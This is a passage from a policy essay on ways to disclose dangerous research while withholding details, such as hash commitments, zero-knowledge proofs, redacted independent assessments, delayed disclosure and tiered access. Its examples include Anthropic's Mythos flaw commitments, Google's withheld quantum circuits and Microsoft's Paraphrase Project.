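The toy version is easy to cheat with because it has only 1,000 possible results. HER also gives 861, so the author could have written one word and revealed the other. Real hash functions prevent this by having vastly more possible results. The standard function SHA-3-224 has 2^224, or about 27 followed by 66 zeros, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents that produce the same result.

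Even a long hash doesn't protect a short or predictable document. If the secret is the name of a well-known program, an outsider can hash every likely name until one matches. Authors can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before they hash it, and publishing the string when they reveal the document.

### The Mythos Preview commitments

Anthropic used hash commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to about 50 organisations, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so the team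 described most of them only in general terms.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves accountable, they published 15 hashes of flaw reports and working demonstrations, covering targets such as web browsers, cryptography libraries and a phone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

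A commitment shows almost nothing until the researchers open it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files could be empty. Readers can't tell from a hash whether the file behind it describes a browser attack or something harmless. If the commitment has a deadline, they can at least hold the researchers to a promise.

Once the hashed documents were released, readers could confirm that Anthropic had them in April and test whether the flaws were real. They still couldn't tell from the documents whether the model had found the flaws without help, or how many attempts had failed first. They would also need to know what happened to every hash on the list, because a dishonest group could publish hashes of 100 guesses and reveal only the correct ones.

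Anthropic does not seem to have opened the 15 commitments. All of them were still bare hashes in July 2026. The deadline was 20 August for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, but Anthropic may have reported some of the flaws later. The ledger on its dashboard, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November, does not account for the original 15. Anthropic may have published some of the same flaws there, but readers can't match them by comparing hashes because the ledger uses a longer type of hash.

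The ledger improves on the April list by keeping the hash of any commitment Anthropic withdraws and marking it as withdrawn, so the company can't quietly drop its mistakes. The dates are less reassuring, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first published the hash. A commitment is mainly meant to prove that a document existed by a certain date, so a sceptic should date each one only from the first public copy of the ledger that contains its hash.

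### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A hash commitment eventually requires the author to reveal the secret, but a zero-knowledge proof doesn't. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains the idea with a program that adds two numbers. Someone runs it on two secret numbers, 2 and 3, and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

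The same technique works for longer programs. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a public program on a secret input and produces a proof that the program gave the stated output. If the program is a test and the input is a withheld design, the proof shows that the design passes the test.

### The quantum circuits that Google withheld

Google's Quantum AI group used such a proof in March 2026 for a result about breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrency wallets and much internet traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break it using Shor's algorithm, which has been known since 1994. No such computer exists yet, but defenders need to know how large it would have to be, because replacing the cryptography takes years.

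Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that an attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made of hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive basic operation, and the number of these gates largely determines how long the attack takes. On hardware that met the team's assumptions, the attack would take minutes and use fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

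These figures came from two new quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations for a quantum computer. The team published the resources the circuits need, but not the circuits themselves.

Craig Gidney, who designed the key improvement, wanted to publish it as usual. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that people objected because they feared some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. They worried that if quantum computers arrived soon, the details might help attackers more than defenders. The proof was a compromise that gave defenders the numbers they needed to plan without giving attackers the circuits.

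The group had a second reason, specific to cryptocurrency, for wanting outsiders to be able to check its estimate. A currency's value depends partly on public confidence, so a baseless claim that someone can break its cryptography can do damage by itself. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes unsubstantiated estimates as a possible attack on the system. The group also consulted the US government and urged other research teams to disclose such results in the same way.

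### What the proof tested

The proof concerns one part of Shor's algorithm, called point addition, which accounts for most of the cost. The withheld circuits use a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can simulate, so the team could test them without a quantum computer. The test goes like this:

1. The public program reads the secret circuit and uses its contents to generate 9,024 test inputs. The team can't choose easy inputs, because any change to the circuit changes all of them.
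2. The program simulates the circuit on each input and stops with an error if any answer is wrong.
3. It counts the qubits and gates and confirms that they are within the published limits.
4. The virtual machine produces a proof that all of this happened.

If a circuit gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs, its chance of passing would be

0.99^9024 ≈ 2^−130

or less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Rarer errors could get through. A circuit that failed on one input in 10,000 would have a 41% chance of passing, and its designers could make small changes until a version passed. That does little harm here because Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors. It would matter more for something like a safety filter, where one failure in 10,000 might be a disaster.

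The proof also doesn't cover the whole attack. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* notes that the full algorithm needs 28 point additions and several other parts, and that the proof doesn't test them together. At about 2.7 million Toffoli gates each, 28 additions come to 76 million, which leaves some room under the limit of 90 million. Adding up gate counts this way is standard, but readers have to accept it as an argument rather than a proven fact. The same goes for the estimate of physical qubits, which assumes that engineers can keep error rates low in much larger machines than they have built so far.

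Symbolic Software, a cryptography consultancy, also objected to the precedent. Other people can check a published circuit for mistakes, improve it or learn from it, but a zero-knowledge proof only lets them confirm the claim that a team chose to make. The consultancy had no particular doubts about Google but worried about who else might ask for the same trust. It still found the evidence strong enough to advise all its clients to design new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography.

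### A false proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of a circuit that seemed better than both of Google's, with fewer qubits, less than half as many operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's original software accepted the proof as genuine.

The circuit was fake. Trail of Bits had exploited flaws in the program that checked the circuits, making it miscount the resources a circuit used and accept steps that no quantum computer could perform. The circuit used about 6 million Toffoli gates, not the zero claimed. Any expert would have been suspicious of zero, but the same trick could have produced a believable number.

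Google fixed the flaws and revised its paper in April. The flaws didn't affect the paper's scientific claims, since nothing suggested that Google's circuits had exploited them. But until the fix, a reader who relied only on the proof couldn't have told Google's result from a forgery. The mathematics behind the proof was sound, and the weakness was in ordinary software. Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs require readers to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. Authors who plan to use such a proof should have security specialists attack the checking program first.

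The company found the flaws only because Google had published the simulator and clear instructions for generating proofs. Authors who withhold a method should therefore publish as much as they can about the test.

### How outsiders found the circuits

On 1 June 2026 André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, published circuits of nearly the same size, along with the code. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, compares the two sets. These are the figures for one point addition:

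| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits need about 11% fewer gates and about 1.5% more qubits. The secret had lasted 63 days.

Gidney was not surprised. The most resource-intensive step in point addition is a multiplication, and the Google team had already published a better way to do it in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read that paper with the new claim in mind could work out the rest, as Schrottenloher did. Gidney describes secrets as contagious, because keeping one means keeping others. To protect the circuits, Google would have had to withhold the multiplication technique too, and then perhaps other work that used it.

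Teams that build AI systems can have the same problem. A team that withholds a tool from a new paper may have already explained most of it in an earlier one. When a team tests whether agents can rebuild a system from the planned paper, it should include its own earlier papers in the public literature it gives the agents.

Gidney describes three further problems with the proof. Announcing a secret attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that wide attention could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Google's paper led directly to one public competition to design better circuits. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, as Bostrom argued about bombs. And criminals or hostile governments can learn from a proof exactly who knows the secret, and therefore whom to threaten.

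Gidney had enjoyed the experiment but concluded, "We should just publish openly."

### What two months were worth

Nobody could have used the circuits to break anything during those 63 days, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run them. Google plans to finish replacing its own vulnerable cryptography by 2029, and an attacker who has to wait years for the hardware loses almost nothing by getting the circuits in June instead of March.

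The two-month delay would have mattered only if a suitable computer had been about to appear, an attacker had been ready to use the circuits immediately, and defenders had done something useful with the extra time. Gidney thinks such computers could exist within years but puts the chance at less than 50%. Gidney's judgement that the benefits were negligible seems right for this case.

The same 63-day delay could be very valuable for something people can use immediately, such as a software flaw that attackers could exploit today. It would cover 70% of the 90 days that Anthropic initially allows before disclosure, and vendors could use that time to write and distribute a fix. Authors considering a zero-knowledge proof should estimate how long the secret will last and what defenders will do in that time. If they can't name anything defenders will do, the proof is probably not worth the effort.

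Gidney may be too critical of the proof in one respect. Open publication would also have drawn attention to the problem and shown that a solution existed, and it would have revealed the circuits on the first day. Drawing attention and showing that a solution exists therefore count against a proof only when the alternative is to say nothing. The danger of coercion counts against a proof even when the alternative is open publication, because open publication removes that danger.

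Secrecy also made the result less useful to honest readers. According to Ivezic, security teams could use the estimate with confidence only after Schrottenloher published working circuits that they could inspect. Trail of Bits adds that a proof can show that a fix is urgent but can't replace the eventual release of technical details, which defenders rely on.

This method would work for few claims about AI systems. It requires a test that a program can run, so it can't show that a robot made a certain compound. Proving that a withheld agent solves 78% of its test tasks would mean running the whole agent inside the virtual machine. Generating proofs takes a lot of computation even for much smaller programs, so this is probably impractical for a large language model. It would be easier to prove that the agent had found an input that crashes a particular program, but the proof would reveal which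 program to attack.

### An assessor who reads everything

Many important claims, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research, are too broad for a program to test. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, investigated that question at Anthropic in 2026. The work lasted 11 weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no other payment.

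METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

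Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In return, METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing and which conclusions rest on it.

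An assessor with this access can also compare what a company tells the public with what it writes in private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private, where its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup and it considered more than twofold plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

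The difference mattered because a factor of two was relevant to an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. A hash or zero-knowledge proof could not have revealed that a public summary expressed more confidence than the private text it summarized.

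METR's access still had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models. It relied on records and interviews supplied by the company. The METR team did not all agree on the main estimate. Another assessor might have read the same evidence differently, and outsiders can't examine it to decide who is right.

### Whether the redactions were justified

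Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR quoted this explanation but, as Brinsa points out, did not endorse it. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the redactions were justified on balance. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR did not assess whether leaving out non-public evidence was appropriate. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted except where the text said so.

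When an assessor says that the conclusions depend on hidden evidence, readers learn how much they must take on trust, but not whether the company had a good reason to hide the evidence. The assessor is often the only outsider who can judge that, so agreements with assessors should allow them to say, at least in general terms, whether the redactions were justified.

In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White called the information highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could speed up other developers' work, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but not from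 a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is useful. If the danger is that competitors will learn something, letting a few more people read the information in confidence adds little risk. Anthropic's explanation also mixes a commercial reason with a safety one. Disclosure might well harm both the company's business and safety, but outsiders can't tell which reason led the company to remove a particular passage.

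### Danger as publicity

A company that says its system is too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful the system is. If nobody can check the claim, the company gets the publicity even if the claim is false.

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that Anthropic's 244-page report on Mythos Preview did not count the previously unknown flaws the model had found, list them, break them down by severity or give a false-alarm rate. The claim of "thousands" appeared in the company's announcements instead. The hashes did little to address this complaint, but thinkingaides' *Phase Shift*, written by a non-technical reader, counted them among the reasons for taking the claims seriously. Hashes of unpublished material look rigorous, so they can make a claim more believable without adding any evidence for it.

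Later figures support much of what Anthropic said. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws found by Claude models, and software maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws reported to them. These totals include flaws found by models other than Mythos Preview, so they don't show how much that model contributed, but they are strong evidence that the flaws were real.

The dashboard gives less support to the most alarming claims. Claude's severity ratings exactly match those of the outside firms for 88% of 1,868 findings. But of the 302 flaws that Claude rated critical, the firms gave the same rating to only 170, or 56%, and rated most of the others high, one level lower. Anthropic explains that the firms take account of each project's own rules for rating severity, which tends to lower their ratings. In April, Carlini and colleagues projected more than a thousand additional critical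 flaws if their early results held up. The firms have rated 189 of the 1,868 findings critical, although most of the candidates still await review.

A company can publish how many findings outsiders have checked, how many were wrong and how often experts lowered the severity. These figures don't describe any unpatched flaw, so they don't help anyone attack a computer. The company can also set a date for opening its commitments and keep to it. Anthropic could still answer part of the objection by accounting for each of its 15 original hashes, opening those whose flaws have been fixed and giving a new date for the rest.

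## Releasing withheld parts later, or only to approved people

Authors can publish withheld material after a delay or give it only to people they have approved. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time, and approval helps only if the approved people don't pass the material on.

### Waiting for a fix

Security researchers have the most practice with planned delays. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw begins by telling the people who can fix it, then publishes the details once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The deadline, often 90 days, pressures vendors that might otherwise leave customers exposed for years.

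Delaying release works when somebody can fix the problem and the fix reaches users before attackers do. Researchers writing about a hacking agent can delay publishing the flaws it has found, but they have to decide separately whether to release the agent.

Two critical flaws in PHP leaked in October 2026, one day before their scheduled disclosure and patches, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and the flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Security researchers had found them while auditing PHP with the help of OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). PHP's maintainers released the fixes on 21 October.

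*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, apparently before the leak. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out. Either word had already got out unnoticed, or someone had found the flaws independently, which is plausible now that anyone can audit code with an AI model. The delay was supposed to keep the flaws secret from attackers, but it failed to do so for at least the last four days.

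Releasing the patches didn't end the danger either. Mass activity began shortly afterwards, and many servers run outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether they had it. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The damage may have been small. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported successful attacks on decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation by 26 October.

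A team that plans a delay can prepare for a leak. It should tell as few people as possible, have the fix and a plain notice to users ready well before the planned date, and agree on who can bring that date forward. It also shouldn't publish working details as soon as a patch is released, because a patch protects only the people who have installed it.

### GPT-2's four stages

In 2019, with no patch to wait for, OpenAI tried a staged release of its text generator GPT-2, publishing it in parts and reviewing the effects before each new step. It released four sizes of the same model, with 124 million learned numbers in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

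Other people made their own copies of GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the largest version. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced a copy of that version in June but decided against releasing it after talking to OpenAI and others. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The two Brown University students published their copy on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third stage. Anyone could therefore download a similar model for the last two and a half months that OpenAI withheld its own.

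When OpenAI released the largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its detector recognised about 95% of the text this version produced, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Outside researchers had also found that people rated this version's text as only slightly more credible than text from the version released before it.

The lack of misuse may mean that the model was never very dangerous, rather than that the delay worked. The Brown copy supports that reading because it was public for months without any obvious harm. The delay did give outsiders time to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it.

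A staged release makes the most sense when the stages differ by degree, so that a small version gives some warning of what a larger one will do. Many systems don't divide into stages like these. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that a biological design system may be difficult to share incrementally, because a person either has access to it or doesn't.

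### The Paraphrase Project

Researchers on Microsoft's Paraphrase Project found that AI protein-design tools could disguise hazardous proteins from the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. They delayed publication while companies updated the software, which now catches most of the disguised versions but not all. They then restricted access to the material that would still be dangerous after the update.

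The project began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, came to the workshop with a copy of their paper. In The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), Horvitz recalls McKelvey telling them, "You probably don't want to distribute this." *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's web page, dates their technical report to 27 October 2023. *Science* published the full paper almost two years later, on 2 October 2025.

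For ten months the team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to write the fixes and distribute them around the world. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* compares this to keeping a "zero-day", a security flaw with no patch yet, confidential until people can protect themselves. The team had a much easier job than PHP's maintainers because it didn't have to persuade millions of website owners to install anything. It published only after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

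The fixes didn't settle how much to publish. Over several weeks, Horvitz's team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some urged full openness so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, and others wanted restraint. (Reviewers of an earlier report on the pilot study had also disagreed about the risk.)

The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the team's first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team was trying to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. Any team that plans only to cut details risks the same result, because a journal may accept that some details are dangerous and still refuse a paper that nobody can check.

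### How a scientist gets the withheld material

The public can read the article and a supplement. The team sorted its data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, manages access to the tiers.

An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Anyone it approves must sign an agreement before receiving data. Its terms depend on the user and the material, and include a promise not to disclose the data.

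The arrangement also provides for declassifying material when the risk subsides, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and access permanently, modelled on the one behind Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI. Most withheld code has no such protection, and getting access to it later depends on whether a single research group still responds to requests.

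Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The team used the arrangement again for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), where they call their supplementary data a potential information hazard and direct requests for it to IBBIS.

It is hard to judge how well the arrangement works, because IBBIS does not seem to have published how many requests it has received or granted. If it has approved 30 laboratories and several have reproduced the results, the arrangement has replaced open publication fairly well, but if only three people have ever applied, it is mostly just storing the material. IBBIS could publish the numbers of requests, approvals and refusals, along with the usual waiting time, without revealing anything about the proteins.

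Independence is another weak point. IBBIS is one of the affiliations listed on the follow-up paper, and Microsoft funds the access programme. A scientist who suspects that the results are wrong therefore has to apply to an organisation with some stake in their being right. The expert committee makes this less worrying, but it would help more if the agreements explicitly allowed approved users to publish a failed reproduction, as long as they leave out the hazardous details.

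### Grading the tools

The Paraphrase team designed its tiers for one study, but *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes access levels that any developer of such tools could use. Managed access means giving sensitive material only to approved people under stated conditions. Carter and Butchello wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) after studying six organisations that had tried or considered managed access.

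Their four levels depend mainly on the harm someone could do by misusing a tool. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike those in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. A program that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it, would be at level 4.

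What a user has to show depends on the level and on whether the user gets a copy of the tool or only sends requests to it through an API.

| Risk level | To get the full model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 (low) | Identity and a legitimate affiliation | Nothing |
| 3 (medium) | The same, plus a reason for using the tool | Identity and a legitimate affiliation |
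| 4 (high) | The same, plus a specific project that requires it | Identity, affiliation and a reason |

For a level 2 model, an institutional email address might be enough. At level 3 the developer might hold a video call or check a passport, and look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. At level 4 the developer would also check the project's funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the work. Carter and Butchello note that DNA companies already demand more than this from customers who order sequences resembling those of a pathogen or toxin.

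API users face lighter checks because they never hold a copy of the model. The host can watch for odd patterns of requests, keep the model's safeguards in place and refuse to answer. People who download a model can remove its safeguards and share it, so Carter and Butchello want licences at levels 3 and 4 to forbid further sharing.

The framework's main weakness is that developers assess the risk of their own tools. Carter and Butchello say the most accurate assessment would involve biosecurity experts, but admit that many developers have no access to any. In their case studies, organisations often judged the risk ad hoc and with little guidance. Epoch AI's survey of biological models suggests that many developers don't assess the risk even informally.

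### Grading the data

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026), Bloomfield and colleagues propose instead to grade pathogen data using the five Biosecurity Data Levels. They call on governments, funders and other organisations to restrict a narrow set of data and to reassess the restrictions regularly.

The two proposals differ most in who makes the decisions.

| | NTI's framework | Biosecurity Data Levels |
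|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Biological AI tools, by how someone could misuse them | New pathogen data, by what a model could learn from it |
| Who assigns the level | The developer, ideally with expert help | The researcher, before collecting the data; a committee then reviews the choice |
| Who writes the rules | Each developer or hosting platform adapts the guidance | An independent government board |
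| What users must show | From nothing (level 1) to a specific project (level 4) | Nothing at level 0; proof of identity from level 2; approval of the intended use from level 3; advance screening at level 4 |
| Who has to follow it | Anyone who chooses to | Every scientist, whoever funds the work |

Bloomfield and colleagues call the proposed authority the Pathogen Data Board. It would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, and would review the most concerning experiments itself. They don't trust self-regulation here, because researchers and the agencies that fund them may not be objective about the risks of their own work. They also want researchers to have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and its decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

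A developer can adopt NTI's framework immediately, but the data levels need legislation to work as intended. Funding agencies could still start with rules for their own grantees.

Controls on models and controls on data would probably work better together than separately, because a model's level of risk can change after its release. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was effective and selective, but that the effect might not survive further training. Restricting access to the missing data might stop someone who has already downloaded the model from training it on that data, which controls on the model can't do.

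The levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would apply only to newly created data, and a great deal of viral sequence data has been in open databases for years. How much protection the levels give therefore depends on whether, as Bloomfield and colleagues assume, the dangerous abilities require new laboratory measurements.

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia academic argues that much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how its mutations affected infection and immunity, might have fallen under the restricted levels. Bloomfield and colleagues' exception for significant outbreaks answers most of this objection, but somebody has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and scientists need the data most in the weeks before anyone is sure. An automatic trigger for the exception, such as a declaration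 by a health authority, would at least avoid a separate argument about releasing the data while people are still debating the outbreak.

### What happens once someone has a copy

Brase doubted that tiered access could control anything for long. "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control," he told the National Academies workshop.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose each approved user has a 1% chance per year of leaking the material, whether through malice, carelessness or a stolen laptop. With n users over t years, the chance of at least one leak is

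1 − 0.99^(n × t)

That gives a 22% chance of a leak over five years with five users, and a 92% chance with 50. A signed agreement may reduce the yearly risk and help identify who leaked the file, but it can't undo a leak. A managed-access system that hands out files therefore only delays their spread, and the delay is shorter the more scientists it serves.

Brase's objection is much weaker if users never receive the file. They could instead use an API or a trusted research environment, where approved scientists run their code where the data is stored and take away only checked results. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way for health records. Bloomfield and colleagues would use such environments for the two highest data levels, and would not let anyone take out a model trained on the most hazardous data. They acknowledge that existing environments haven't been shown to work for large-scale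 AI training.

These arrangements also suit scientists who mainly want to check a result, because they can run new tests on a model without having a copy of it. They are less suitable for someone who wants to examine the model's internals or build on it, which is one reason Carter and Butchello still provide for full access at every level.

### Whether openness should stay the default

Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that the community should practise "open science by default", with controlled access only for very specific needs. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan wasn't sure that total openness should still be the default. He argued that dangerous biology has become cheaper and easier, so the balance of risks and benefits may have changed. He added that scientists have long accepted controls on data about human subjects.

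Gitter's and NTI's proposals differ less in practice than they seem to. Both grading systems leave their lowest level completely open, and Gitter gave feedback on NTI's report. They disagree mainly over doubtful cases, where the default determines who has to make the argument. Gitter's default seems right for most tools, because somebody who wants to restrict a program for designing better enzymes ought to explain why. It is harder to defend for a model with new experimental data on dangerous pathogens, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken restriction, is permanent.

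That compromise depends on the dangerous part staying small. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, considers it an open question whether controls can focus on data linked to human pathogens or will need to cover more kinds of biological data. If the controls have to be broad, Gitter's objection becomes much stronger.

Academic researchers also have a career incentive to release their work openly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion and tenure committees, says those committees took years to recognise the value of open-source software, and that most still wouldn't count a managed-access release as a comparable contribution. A young researcher who restricts access to a model may therefore lose credit, even if everyone agrees that the restriction was right.

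### Who gets turned away

Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that they would disadvantage researchers at newer or poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person rather than automated checks to make the decisions.

This is worse when malicious applicants are rare. James Diggans says in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that Twist Bioscience has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. Suppose one in 1,000 applicants to a managed-access system is malicious, and the checks stop 90% of them but wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants. Out of 1,000 applicants, the system would refuse about 50 honest scientists and, on average, 0.9 malicious ones. That could still be worthwhile if the material could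 start a pandemic, but nearly everyone refused would be innocent, and they wouldn't be a random sample of scientists.

An appeal process would help, as would asking poorer laboratories what evidence they can realistically supply. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested at the National Academies workshop that scientists with fewer resources could give their views while others are designing the rules.

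Carter and Butchello also argue that an API can be fairer than open release. A laboratory without powerful computers or a skilled programmer can't do much with a downloaded model, but it can use one that someone else runs. This is a good reply as long as the service is free or cheap and the users trust the host. Foreign scientists may hesitate to use a platform run by the US government. Some American scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

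*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes screening the output of biological design tools and monitoring users for behaviour that doesn't fit their declared research. The system would rely on existing institutions and need no new laws, so it would be quick to set up, but scientists without a well-known institution could have trouble getting access.

### Who pays

Somebody has to check applicants, write the agreements, run the computers and maintain the software after the original team has moved on. In one of Carter and Butchello's case studies, a small, unnamed international organisation whose description closely matches IBBIS expected to spend time verifying each user. It also expected that it might have to pay lawyers for help with data agreements and export controls.

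Yassif told the National Academies workshop that such systems would cost more than independent academics and small start-ups can afford, and wanted government funders to support them. Carter and Butchello ask funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared research environment, which could then charge fees to cover its running costs.

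In a memo published by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) argues for federal managed-access infrastructure on the grounds that controls make it safe to open up government data. This may be the most persuasive argument for a legislature, because the money would get scientists more data as well as prevent some disasters.

Most research groups can't pay for their own solution as Microsoft could, but those without a sponsor can sometimes use an existing system. The research data repository Dryad, for instance, checks every submission for sensitive material and refers authors to repositories with more controlled access when it decides not to publish something. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad told the National Academies workshop that tiered access could be relatively easy to build, but she thought it was harder to decide who should be responsible for it. She didn't want that job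 to fall to the researchers.

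## Who reviews the decision, and at what stage

Researchers usually make the first decision about what to release. Funders, employers, preprint servers, editors and conference reviewers can then ask them to change that decision. Reviewers who see the work late have fewer options, because by then the system exists and the team may already have described it publicly.

| Stage | Who can review | What they can still change |
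|---|---|---|
| Funding | Funders and the experts they consult | Whether the project happens, what data it uses, what the grant requires the team to release |
| Research | The institution's or company's review board | The design, the test tasks, the release plan |
| Preprint | The server's screeners | Whether that server posts the paper |
| Journal or conference | Editors, peer reviewers, ethics reviewers | The text and the artefacts, unless a preprint is already out |
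| Code repository | Usually nobody | Warnings attached to files that people may have already copied |

### Before the grant

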